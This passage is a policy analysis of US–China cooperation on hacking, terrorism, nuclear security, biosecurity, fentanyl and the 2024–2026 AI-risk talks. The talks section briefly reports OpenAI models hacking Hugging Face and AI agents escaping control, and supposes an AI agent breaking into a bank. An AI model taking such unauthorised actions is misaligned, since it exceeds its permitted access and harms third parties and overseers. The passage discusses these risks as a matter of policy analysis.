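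Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, offers several explanations for the erosion. Xi may have seen the promise as a personal one to Obama that expired when Obama left office. The missing definition also mattered because much advanced technology has both civilian and military uses, so China could regard stealing it as national security work. Trump's officials made that argument easier by treating economic security as part of national security. Segal and Laskai add that American tariffs and investment restrictions left China with little to gain from restraint.

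An AI agreement that banned "malicious" use without defining the term would have the same weakness. A narrower promise to answer requests about particular attacks might last longer, because each side could count how many requests the other had answered.

### When sheltering stops paying

The sheltering example at the start left out what a host may gain from the hackers, such as intelligence or bribes. Let *k* be the burden of policing the hackers, *v* their value to the host, *h* the harm they do in the host country and *s* the penalty that foreign governments impose for sheltering them. The host gains from sheltering them as long as *k* + *v* is greater than *h* + *s*. In the example, *k* was 3 and *h* was 2, so a penalty above 1 was enough to end the sheltering. If the hackers are also worth 4 to the host, the penalty has to exceed 5.

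Russia's choice of whom to arrest fits this well. In September 2024 Western authorities seized the servers of the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex and related services, which American officials accused of laundering over $1 billion. About a week later Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million. Recorded Future argues that money launderers were expendable because they gave the security services little intelligence, while Conti's leaders gave them a lot.

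The size of *s* depends on which penalties the foreign government can still threaten, because a threat works only if the host believes that good behaviour will spare it. In 2015 the United States could still choose whether to impose sanctions on Chinese companies, and Xi wanted a successful visit. In January 2022 Russia could still hope for something in return for arresting REvil's members. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States imposed most of its available penalties for reasons unrelated to hacking, so Russia had little more to lose by sheltering hackers.

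AI could raise *h* if it made attacks less discriminating. The tacit rule depends on experienced gangs that know whom to avoid, and cheap open models let many more people launch attacks, some of whom will not know the rule or care about it. AI may also lower *v*, because an intelligence service with capable models of its own needs criminals' skills less, although it may still want someone else to blame.

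Earlier attacks give reason to doubt that harm at home would be enough to change a state's behavior. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including China and Russia, and the Russian interior ministry lost the use of about 1,000 machines. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to North Korea. A month later Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread back to the Russian oil company Rosneft. Neither China nor Russia broke with North Korea over WannaCry, and Russia went on hacking Ukraine.

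A host can also keep sheltering hackers while arresting the few who hit its own hospitals, which would strengthen the tacit rule against attacking targets at home. AI agents might make that rule easier to follow, since their operators could tell them to check where a target is before attacking. Indiscriminate attacks would therefore give a host more reason to cooperate mainly if it could not tell in advance which hackers would hit it, or if the hackers could not control where their software spread. In either case, China would have a stronger reason than Russia to cooperate, because it has far more businesses and computers to lose.

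## US–China cooperation on terrorism, proliferation and biosecurity

The United States and China have worked together against third parties on and off for 25 years. Chan fairly calls their past cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs limited, but a few projects fully achieved their aims, and others stopped because of disputes unrelated to terrorism or drugs.

### After September 11

China had its own reasons to back the American campaign against al-Qaeda. It blamed bombings in the 1990s on separatists among the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang, and some Uighur activists had reportedly trained in Afghanistan. Kan (2010), in *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation*, reports that Chinese experts came to Washington for talks two weeks after the September 11th attacks. In 2002 China let the FBI open an office in Beijing, which the Americans had long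 wanted, and the two governments began regular meetings on terrorist financing. That December a senior State Department official, James Kelly, said they were sharing information "to an unprecedented extent".

The results of the sharing are hard to judge because neither government has published much about them. The sharing did help to calm relations after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001. By 2005 American officials were saying that China could do more, and from 2007 they complained about Chinese-made weapons turning up in Afghanistan.

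The two countries cooperated more concretely on screening shipping containers. Under the Container Security Initiative, which Washington launched in 2002, American customs officers work in foreign ports and pick out containers that might hide a weapon. Local officers then scan or open them before the ship sails. China agreed to take part in 2003, and American teams started work in Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2005. The Americans could only ask for inspections, so the scheme depended on Chinese officers carrying them out. But China had a reason to cooperate, because its exporters wanted their goods to pass quickly through American ports, and the two sides could inspect containers without agreeing on who was a terrorist.

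### Who counts as a terrorist

In August 2002 the United States froze the assets of the East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a Uighur militant group, and joined China in asking the UN to list it. Few people had heard of ETIM before a Chinese government report that January, and no group using the name had claimed any of the attacks of the 1990s. American officials cited links to al-Qaeda and denied that they were doing Beijing a favour. But Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage announced the decision in Beijing, where he also thanked China for its support at the UN.

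Washington listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) but refused to list any other Uighur organisation. The American order used against ETIM defines terrorism as violent or dangerous acts that seem intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. Chinese officials group terrorism with separatism and extremism as "three evil forces", so they can put a peaceful campaigner for independence in the same category as a bomber. In December 2003 China's Ministry of Public Security named four organisations as terrorist, including an exile youth congress and an information centre. It also published a list of wanted individuals, the first of whom Pakistani troops had killed two months earlier.

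The disagreement affected 22 Uighurs whom the United States held at Guantanamo Bay. The United States reportedly let Chinese interrogators see them in September 2002, but it refused to send them to China and spent years looking for other countries to take them. By early 2010, Albania, Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland had accepted 17 of them.

In February 2018 American aircraft bombed camps in north-eastern Afghanistan that, according to US commanders, supported the operations of the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM). In November 2020 the State Department removed the group from a terrorist list, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that it still existed. By then China had detained perhaps a million or more Uighurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang in the name of fighting terrorism, and American officials no longer wanted to support that claim. Beijing accused Washington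 of double standards, and the UN kept ETIM on its own list.

China has also protected people whom Washington considers terrorists. For years, until May 2019, it blocked UN sanctions on Masood Azhar, the Pakistani leader of a group that attacks India. The United States has meanwhile widened its definition of terrorism to include drug gangs. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged six Chinese citizens with trying to support a Mexican cartel that the United States classes as a terrorist organisation.

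An AI agreement against terrorist users would run into the same dispute over who counts as a terrorist if Beijing asked an American company to cut off a Uighur activist. The two governments would find it easier to agree on prohibited conduct, such as trying to make a pathogen more dangerous.

### From nuclear supplier to member of the regimes

China, which had helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, gradually accepted the rules against such help. It joined the IAEA in 1984, the NPT in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. China-US Focus notes that China built its export controls with American encouragement, from company compliance programmes to national laws.

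In October 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. In return, the United States brought into force a dormant 1985 agreement that allowed American companies to sell reactors to China. China seems to have largely kept its promise on nuclear technology, but the United States continued to accuse Chinese companies of selling missile parts to Iran. When China applied in 2004 to join the group of states that restrict missile exports, its members did not admit it.

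The two countries later worked together directly on Iran's nuclear programme. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, American and Chinese scientists were helping Iran redesign a reactor at Arak so that it could no longer make much plutonium. This time the United States withdrew, under President Donald Trump in 2018. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

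### North Korea

North Korea is a harder case because China has more at stake there. China does not want a nuclear-armed neighbour, but it also fears that a North Korean economic collapse would send refugees across the border and perhaps bring American troops up to it.

China hosted six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear programme from 2003 and voted for UN sanctions after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. Cooperation peaked in 2017, when North Korea tested intercontinental missiles and its most powerful bomb. China voted for Security Council resolutions that banned most of North Korea's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. By China's own customs figures, its imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent in 2018.

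The pressure on North Korea did not last. UN experts reported coal shipments into Chinese waters and illegal transfers of oil at sea, and from 2019 China and Russia proposed easing the sanctions. In May 2022 both vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened them. In 2024, when Russia ended the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, China abstained. The eight understandings that Xinhua listed after the September 2026 summit cover Iran but not North Korea.

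Coe and Vaynman's theory of superpower collusion predicts that neither power will protect an offender to annoy the other. China's 2017 votes for sanctions on North Korea fit that prediction, but its 2022 veto of new ones does not. Sanctions meant an ongoing loss of trade for China and friction with a neighbour, and as its relations with Washington worsened, it had less reason to keep accepting both.

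### The nuclear security centre in Beijing

Nuclear weapons scientists from the two countries began technical exchanges in 1994. These stopped in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs and partly blamed the exchanges. Four Stanford experts found no evidence that Chinese visitors had abused their access, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017), but many Chinese scientists felt insulted. China asked for a formal apology and never got one.

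After the September 11 attacks, the scientists could turn to a less sensitive subject, protecting nuclear material from theft. China promised at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit to build a training centre, and in January 2011 the two governments agreed to build it together, as Thorpe recounts. The centre opened on the outskirts of Beijing on March 18, 2016. A Chinese state agency runs it, and the United States supplied much of the equipment for analysing seized nuclear material.

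Trainees at the centre practise in a mock storage bunker where razor wire drops from the ceiling. If that doesn't stop an intruder, machines fill the room with fog to give guards time to arrive. A tactical team from Kazakhstan trained there in 2017. The US Department of Energy obtained an exception to US law so that it could send the centre a small plutonium sample for calibrating instruments.

Scientists from China's weapons laboratory had not taken part by 2017. When the centre opened, Zhang wrote that the United States and China were cooperating on every area of nuclear security except the military one, which was arguably the most important. Russia, by contrast, had let Americans into most of its warhead storage sites.

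Official work then declined. In 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear weapons because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires*. NTI says strategic competition has also "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still held a Track II dialogue at the centre in July 2026. They agreed that people should stay involved in every decision AI makes at a nuclear plant, but they could not commit their governments.

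### The reactors in Ghana and Nigeria

China built nine small research reactors of one design, four at home and one each in Ghana, Nigeria, Syria, Pakistan and Iran. Scientists use them to analyse samples and train students. Each had a core of about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to around 90 percent, a level suitable for a bomb, and such reactors are often on university campuses with little security. Fresh or lightly used highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive, so a thief could handle it fairly safely.

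In 2009 American and Chinese officials agreed to convert the reactors to low-enriched uranium, which is not directly usable in a weapon. According to Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress's *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, the United States would spend $1.7 million on a facility in China for testing new cores, and China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied.

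Reactors of this kind are useful for the neutrons they produce, and ordinary low-enriched fuel in the same space would produce fewer. The engineers therefore redesigned the fuel rods for Nigeria's reactor to hold almost ten times as much uranium, enriched to only 13 percent. Although that was about a seventh of the old enrichment, the new core contained almost 40 percent more uranium-235 than the old one, enough to maintain the reactor's performance. Chinese and American laboratories did the calculations together, and China converted its own prototype in 2016.

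#### Ghana

Ghana's reactor was the first of its type outside China to be converted, according to NNSA (2017), the American agency in charge of the work. Technicians removed the old core in August 2016, and the reactor began running on the new one on July 13, 2017.

*HEU Removal from MNSR Reactors* (Bolshinsky and Hintze, 2024) describes how the old core was returned to China. It left Accra on August 27 in a Russian container on a large cargo plane, stopped in Morocco and Russia, and two days after departure reached the Chinese institute that had designed the reactor. Nigerian specialists then practised the removal in four training sessions in Ghana.

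#### Nigeria

Nigeria was more dangerous. Communal violence killed dozens of people near the site in October 2018, and the regional governor imposed a curfew as the team was about to fly in from Ghana. American diplomats obtained an exemption, but the team had to fit several days of work into 24 hours. Defense News' *How the US and China collaborated to get nuclear material out* (2019) describes the day.

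The plane landed at 1:30 a.m. on October 23 with American, British, Norwegian and Chinese experts and Czech and Russian contractors on board. They set up a platform at the reactor over a pool six metres deep, lowered a grapple and raised the core into a shielded cask. An IAEA inspector sealed the outer container by 10 p.m. Nigerian soldiers guarded it for five weeks while officials arranged permission to fly over other countries, and the core arrived in China on December 6.

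The removal of the Nigerian core went ahead even though relations between Washington and Beijing were terrible at the time. Hours before the team started work, Trump threatened to build up the American nuclear arsenal and named China as one of the countries he meant to warn. The core landed in China just after news broke that Canada had arrested a Chinese technology executive. The removal cost about $5.5 million, of which the United States paid $4.3 million, Britain $900,000 and Norway $290,000. China paid nothing but took the uranium back.

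#### What the conversions were worth

The IAEA's *Nigeria Converts its Research Reactor from HEU to LEU Fuel* reports that all 11 of Africa's working research reactors then ran on low-enriched fuel. The two cores together had held only about 2 kilograms of uranium-235, about 8 percent of the IAEA's rough threshold for one bomb. Russia had taken back about a thousand times as much highly enriched uranium from its reactors abroad. A thief who stole either core would have needed material from elsewhere to make a bomb.

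The other three countries, Pakistan, Iran and Syria, are more difficult and had not converted their reactors by 2020. Pakistani researchers did watch the conversion in Ghana, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Research reactor in Ghana converted to LEU* (2017). Syria has since become the most likely to convert next. In June 2026 the head of its atomic energy commission told QNA, Qatar's news agency, that new fuel would help the reactor get around supply restrictions. American and Canadian experts, among others, discussed the project with Syrian officials in Vienna, according to North Press' *Syria discusses low-enriched fuel for MNSR reactor in Vienna*.

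China could easily agree to these terms. Uranium suppliers customarily take it back, and Chinese companies had invested in low-enriched fuel and wanted others to use it. The Americans needed no access to Chinese military sites. Peter Hanlon, who ran the American side, acknowledged that Washington didn't know what China would do with the returned uranium. But another kilogram hardly mattered to a country that already had hundreds of warheads.

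### Disease control and the COVID-19 dispute

American and Chinese health agencies began working closely together after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped train Chinese outbreak investigators and improve flu monitoring. When a new strain of bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China in 2013, Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence almost at once and sent samples to the CDC, which used them to prepare tests and vaccines. Both countries then helped fight Ebola in West Africa.

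US–China public health cooperation was already shrinking before COVID-19. The CDC's staff in China fell from about 47 to 14 in the three years before the pandemic, and an American epidemiologist who had worked inside China's disease control agency left in July 2019 and was not replaced. Nobody can say whether a larger team would have learned of the outbreak sooner.

When COVID-19 spread, Trump blamed China, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan, and China withheld data on early cases from international investigators. Washington later cut off funding to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and in May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal support for dangerous pathogen research in China. The dispute persisted even when relations improved. In September 2026, the White House web page for *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal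 Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on Xi's state visit, still had a menu link to a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19".

Scientists kept working together outside government. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a global network of science academies completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for codes of conduct. Under these principles, scientists should consider how others might misuse their research, manage risks at every stage and take care over what they publish. The guidelines are voluntary, so they may help careful laboratories reduce risks but will not stop someone who means to do harm.

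A Track II meeting in Beijing in November 2025 led to a more specific text. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), published in February, came from the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. They call on the international community to do seven things:

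- make it a shared priority to prevent non-state actors from misusing biology
- join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those that involve AI, and to raise safety standards
- invest in biosecurity, including technical guardrails for AI tools used in biology
- pursue mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and of the customers who place them, in line with each country's laws
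- help experts write joint standards for overseeing research that others could misuse
- develop rules against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which the two organisations believe nobody should ever create
- keep training younger specialists through exchanges and workshops.

The two organisations left out the origin of COVID-19 and government weapons programmes, two subjects on which Washington and Beijing accuse each other. Omitting them probably made agreement possible. Of the organisations' requests, mandatory screening would most directly obstruct an attacker, but it needs legislation that neither organisation can pass.

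### Fentanyl

Practical cooperation can stop and start quickly, as it has on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. In 2016 and 2017, 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl seized on its way into the United States came from China. Chinese chemists could stay within the law by slightly altering a banned molecule. In May 2019, at Trump's urging, China closed this loophole by controlling all fentanyl-related substances as a class. The Congressional Research Service cites a State Department finding that almost none has come directly from China since. Traffickers adapted by buying the ingredients, known as precursors, from Chinese companies and making the drug in Mexico.

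| Date | Between the governments | Drug cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China suspends it |
| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi meet near San Francisco | China resumes it |
| Early 2025 | Trump imposes tariffs, citing fentanyl | China says they "dealt a heavy blow" to it |
| October–November 2025 | Trump and Xi meet, and Washington halves the fentanyl tariff | China controls exports of 13 precursors to North America |
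| May and September 2026 | Two more summits | China controls more chemicals |

China's suspension of drug cooperation with the United States in 2022 was one of eight countermeasures to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that CGTN listed on August 5. China also cancelled three sets of military talks and stopped working with the United States on transnational crime, legal assistance, illegal migrants and climate change. None of these areas of cooperation had anything to do with the visit. To restore drug cooperation, Washington lifted trade restrictions it had imposed on a Chinese police laboratory in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang.

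Because the United States wants China's help, China can use the threat of withholding it as leverage. The commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, run by China's state broadcaster, observes that many of the publicised drug cases began with an American request. China has no comparable fentanyl epidemic, so it loses little by ending cooperation. Washington has also used the issue as leverage, through tariffs.

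Police cooperation has increased since the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security set up a joint working group in January 2026. In one case, after American police arrested two men accused of making drugs for prison inmates, the FBI passed on information in May about two Chinese suspects. Chinese police arrested 21 people in August and seized chemicals that were not yet on any control list, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that the two countries also joined the United Arab Emirates in raids on nine online fraud centres that led to 276 arrests.

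American overdose deaths fell from 105,007 in 2023 to about 69,000 in 2025. In congressional testimony, Liu (2026) cites an article in *Science* that attributes the fall to a fentanyl supply shock, possibly linked to Chinese controls on precursors. Wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone and better treatment may also explain part of the fall. The State Department still described China's enforcement in 2025 as "uneven and opaque".

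### Why some of the work survived

The 2019 fentanyl controls stayed in force throughout the 2022 suspension of cooperation. China cancelled meetings and stopped answering American requests, but it did not legalise the drugs again, since that would have harmed its own people and embarrassed its government. A domestic law seems much more durable than a channel between police forces. Compliance with the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, which was not backed by law, declined within a few years.

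The reactor work survived for a different reason. It had a definite end, and the IAEA, Ghana and Nigeria all had a stake in reaching it. Pulling out in October 2018 would have left a Chinese customer without a working reactor and given China little leverage over Washington. Once the uranium had left, later disputes could not undo its removal. Sanctions on North Korea also had clear targets, but China had to keep enforcing them at its own expense.

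This suggests putting as much of an AI agreement as possible into each country's own law. A Chinese rule requiring AI companies to check the customers of their most capable models could outlast a crisis over Taiwan, whereas an arrangement to exchange names of suspected attackers might collapse in the first week. A law can still go unenforced, as many precursor sales have shown, and Beijing would adopt one only if it believed that the attackers threatened China too. The work on the African reactors did not test how much either power would give up, because China gave up only a little uranium held in other countries' reactors and later got it back.

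## The US–China talks on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had held official talks on AI on and off for two and a half years. They had agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither had publicly promised the other that it would restrict a model or cut off a user.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency, and neither side made any commitments. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, in their commentary for Brookings, call the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Zheng, replying to Chan, also blames the lack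 of results on different views of the threat and the change of government in Washington.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each leader already thought this restraint was sensible and did not make his policy depend on the other's. The leaders negotiated only when and where to announce it. Zheng considers the statement largely symbolic but takes it as evidence that rivals can agree about unacceptable risks. This agreement was easy because neither government had to give up anything it wanted, whereas keeping AI from attackers would require companies to change what they sell or publish.

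### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 revived interest in official talks. On May 14, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors and said the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed only that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned technology issues. The aim of stopping non-state actors therefore rested only on Bessent's remarks.

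Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared China was gaining the advantage in AI, and that they expected tighter American controls to follow.

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20 and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's state news agency Xinhua wrote only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Bessent and He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue, apparently not counting the Geneva talks.

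Bessent gave more detail in an interview reported on October 3 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The talks had covered AI agents that escape control and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thought Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" until recently. He claimed they changed their minds partly because the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

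If Bessent is right about this change of mind, it may matter more than the agreements, since Washington cannot restrict the supply of open-weight models without Beijing's help. But the only evidence for the change is one American official's impression. Brown adds that China's spy chief had recently warned about a different risk, the use of AI for information warfare against the Communist Party.

After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25, the two governments published almost identical statements, which ChinaTechNews quotes side by side. The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House announced, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that both leaders would use the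 term "super intelligence" instead of AI, but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

### The Security Council session

During the same week, the heads of two American AI companies asked governments to go much further. On September 23 Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed three stages:

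1. small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
2. systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments
3. a global alert system for AI incidents.

Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which weakens the common argument that no company can slow down while its competitors continue.

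Amodei's first stage would be easy to agree on partly because it would change little. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from making biological weapons, and Resolution 1540 requires them to outlaw attempts by non-state actors. A new ban would add something only if it obliged governments to make AI companies test and restrict their models. Verification would be much harder to agree on, because each side would have to allow some inspection by its rival.

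The companies also had commercial interests at stake. Roytburg observes that extensive testing and verification would be easiest for a few well-funded companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. His company depends on open models, so he had a commercial interest too.

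In his speech to the General Assembly that week, President Donald Trump had already rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Hours later Xi stood next to him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

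China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, contradicted Trump's description of the Chinese position more directly in October. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". So Washington accepts a bilateral channel but no global rules, while Beijing wants both. In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

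### Shenzhen, and the two governments' accounts

In a speech on November 10, before leaving for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to avoid misunderstandings between the two systems. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips for China.

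Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks, and that Trump listed "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy as an area for cooperation.

Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military action autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions only human control of AI in general.

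| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
| New York, September | A proposed system for notifying each other of AI incidents | Discussion of issues "relating to AI" |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, an incident channel and the term "super intelligence" | A dialogue on risks and benefits and an incident channel |
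| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Coordination on AI's security risks, with AI under human control |

The American accounts are more specific than the Chinese ones in every row, and most of the detail comes from Bessent. Beijing may have agreed to what he describes and preferred not to publish it, or he may have presented a conversation as an agreement. It will be hard to hold China to a promise that only an American official has stated.

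Public accounts of the talks have almost stopped mentioning the aim of keeping models from non-state actors. Bessent raised it in May and again when he described the New York talks, but neither the joint wording of September nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions it. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Xi's remark in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) takes this remark from the Chinese account. Officials may still be discussing terrorists and criminals in private, and an "AI incident" could include an attack by either. But on November 20 Bessent described American companies' technological lead, rather than cooperation with Beijing, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

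Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

### How the incident channel might work

The idea is that if something goes seriously wrong with an AI system in one country and could affect the other's security, the first government would tell the second directly, before rumours or a mistaken accusation make matters worse. Lawfare gives the example of an American military AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended. Washington would want the Chinese armed forces to know that this was not an attack.

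The presidents agreed to the channel before their officials had designed it. A week after the September announcement, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. The published statements leave three practical questions unanswered.

#### What counts as an incident

Neither government has published a definition. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If they had hacked a Chinese company instead, the US government would have had to find out in time and decide whether to report an accident by a private company with no military purpose. Bessent said in his October interview that the government's reviews of AI models were voluntary, so officials depend largely on what companies choose to tell them.

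A rough calculation can help predict which incidents a government would report. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese bank. Reporting the accident would do the United States 2 units of harm through embarrassment and disclosed secrets. If Washington stays silent, there is a one in five chance that Beijing will mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack and retaliate, doing 30 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is therefore 6 units, compared with 2 from reporting, so Washington should report the accident.

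If criminals stole an unreleased model from a Chinese company and were likely to use it mostly against Americans, Beijing might expect to lose little by keeping quiet. In that case it would not warn Washington. Self-interest therefore gives the two governments more reason to maintain a channel for accidents that could start a quarrel between them than one for warnings about criminals. To get such warnings, they would have to agree in advance to report certain thefts, and each would have to expect the other to do the same.

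#### Who answers

The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, and a vice premier who handles the economy has led them for China. Neither is an obvious choice for handling a technical emergency. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks sending someone that senior would help only if both sides also brought people who understood cybersecurity, AI, intelligence and the laboratories.

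In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with specialised subgroups that would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity experts. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. However, China cancelled the maritime meetings, among other military talks, when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

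Existing telephone lines have a similar weakness. Lawfare notes that the two governments set up a hotline in 1998 and a line between their defence ministries in 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical officials who already know each other might be more likely to answer, because doing so would not look like a political concession.

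#### What happens after an alert

The September statements do not require either country to reply, investigate, preserve evidence or withdraw a model. The 2015 Obama–Xi agreement was stronger in this respect because it committed both countries to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Godek and Elmgren propose adding consultation and a joint review after each incident, along with shared definitions and routine exchanges of information. Even if the two countries disagreed about blame, a review would show each of them which warnings had arrived too late or made no sense to their recipients.

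### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

Official talks were intermittent, but experts from the two countries kept meeting. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of these dialogues at universities and think tanks. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one since October 2019, and it produced Chan's essay on non-state actors. The essay's three proposals are Chan's own, but the one American and two Chinese participants who replied to him broadly supported the approach. The two rivals will adopt the proposals only if they can do so without giving away too much.

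Chan's first proposal is a common set of limits on what models may produce on cyber, chemical and biological subjects. The governments would reveal little by agreeing on forbidden topics. Checking the limits could reveal more, because testers need precise questions. A list of the questions that American biologists fear most would show which steps they think an attacker cannot manage alone. Each government could instead keep its questions secret, test the other country's released models and report any failures privately. Such limits would still do little about open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals.

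His second proposal is to share information about people who try to misuse AI, including their methods, examples of their requests and perhaps their identities. Of the three proposals, this would help most in catching attackers but would also reveal the most. A request that gets past an American model's safeguards will keep working until the developer fixes the problem, so Chinese intelligence could use it too. Descriptions of suspicious behaviour show what a company watches for, which helps a state's own hackers avoid detection. A suspect might also be a Chinese government contractor like i-Soon, and the warning would then go to the government that hired it.

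The two sides could reduce these risks by sharing only methods that developers had already blocked, without naming anyone. Software companies similarly publish details of a flaw after fixing it. With this information, other AI developers could protect their models, but the police would not learn who was responsible.

Chan's third proposal is an emergency line. The main example is a non-state group that attacks one country and makes the other look responsible. A call could prevent retaliation against the wrong target, although a denial by phone proves nothing by itself. The caller discloses that it has noticed the attack, and perhaps that the attack worked, but each government decides at the time what to say. The emergency line requires the least from both governments, and it is the only one of Chan's proposals that they have publicly agreed to adopt.

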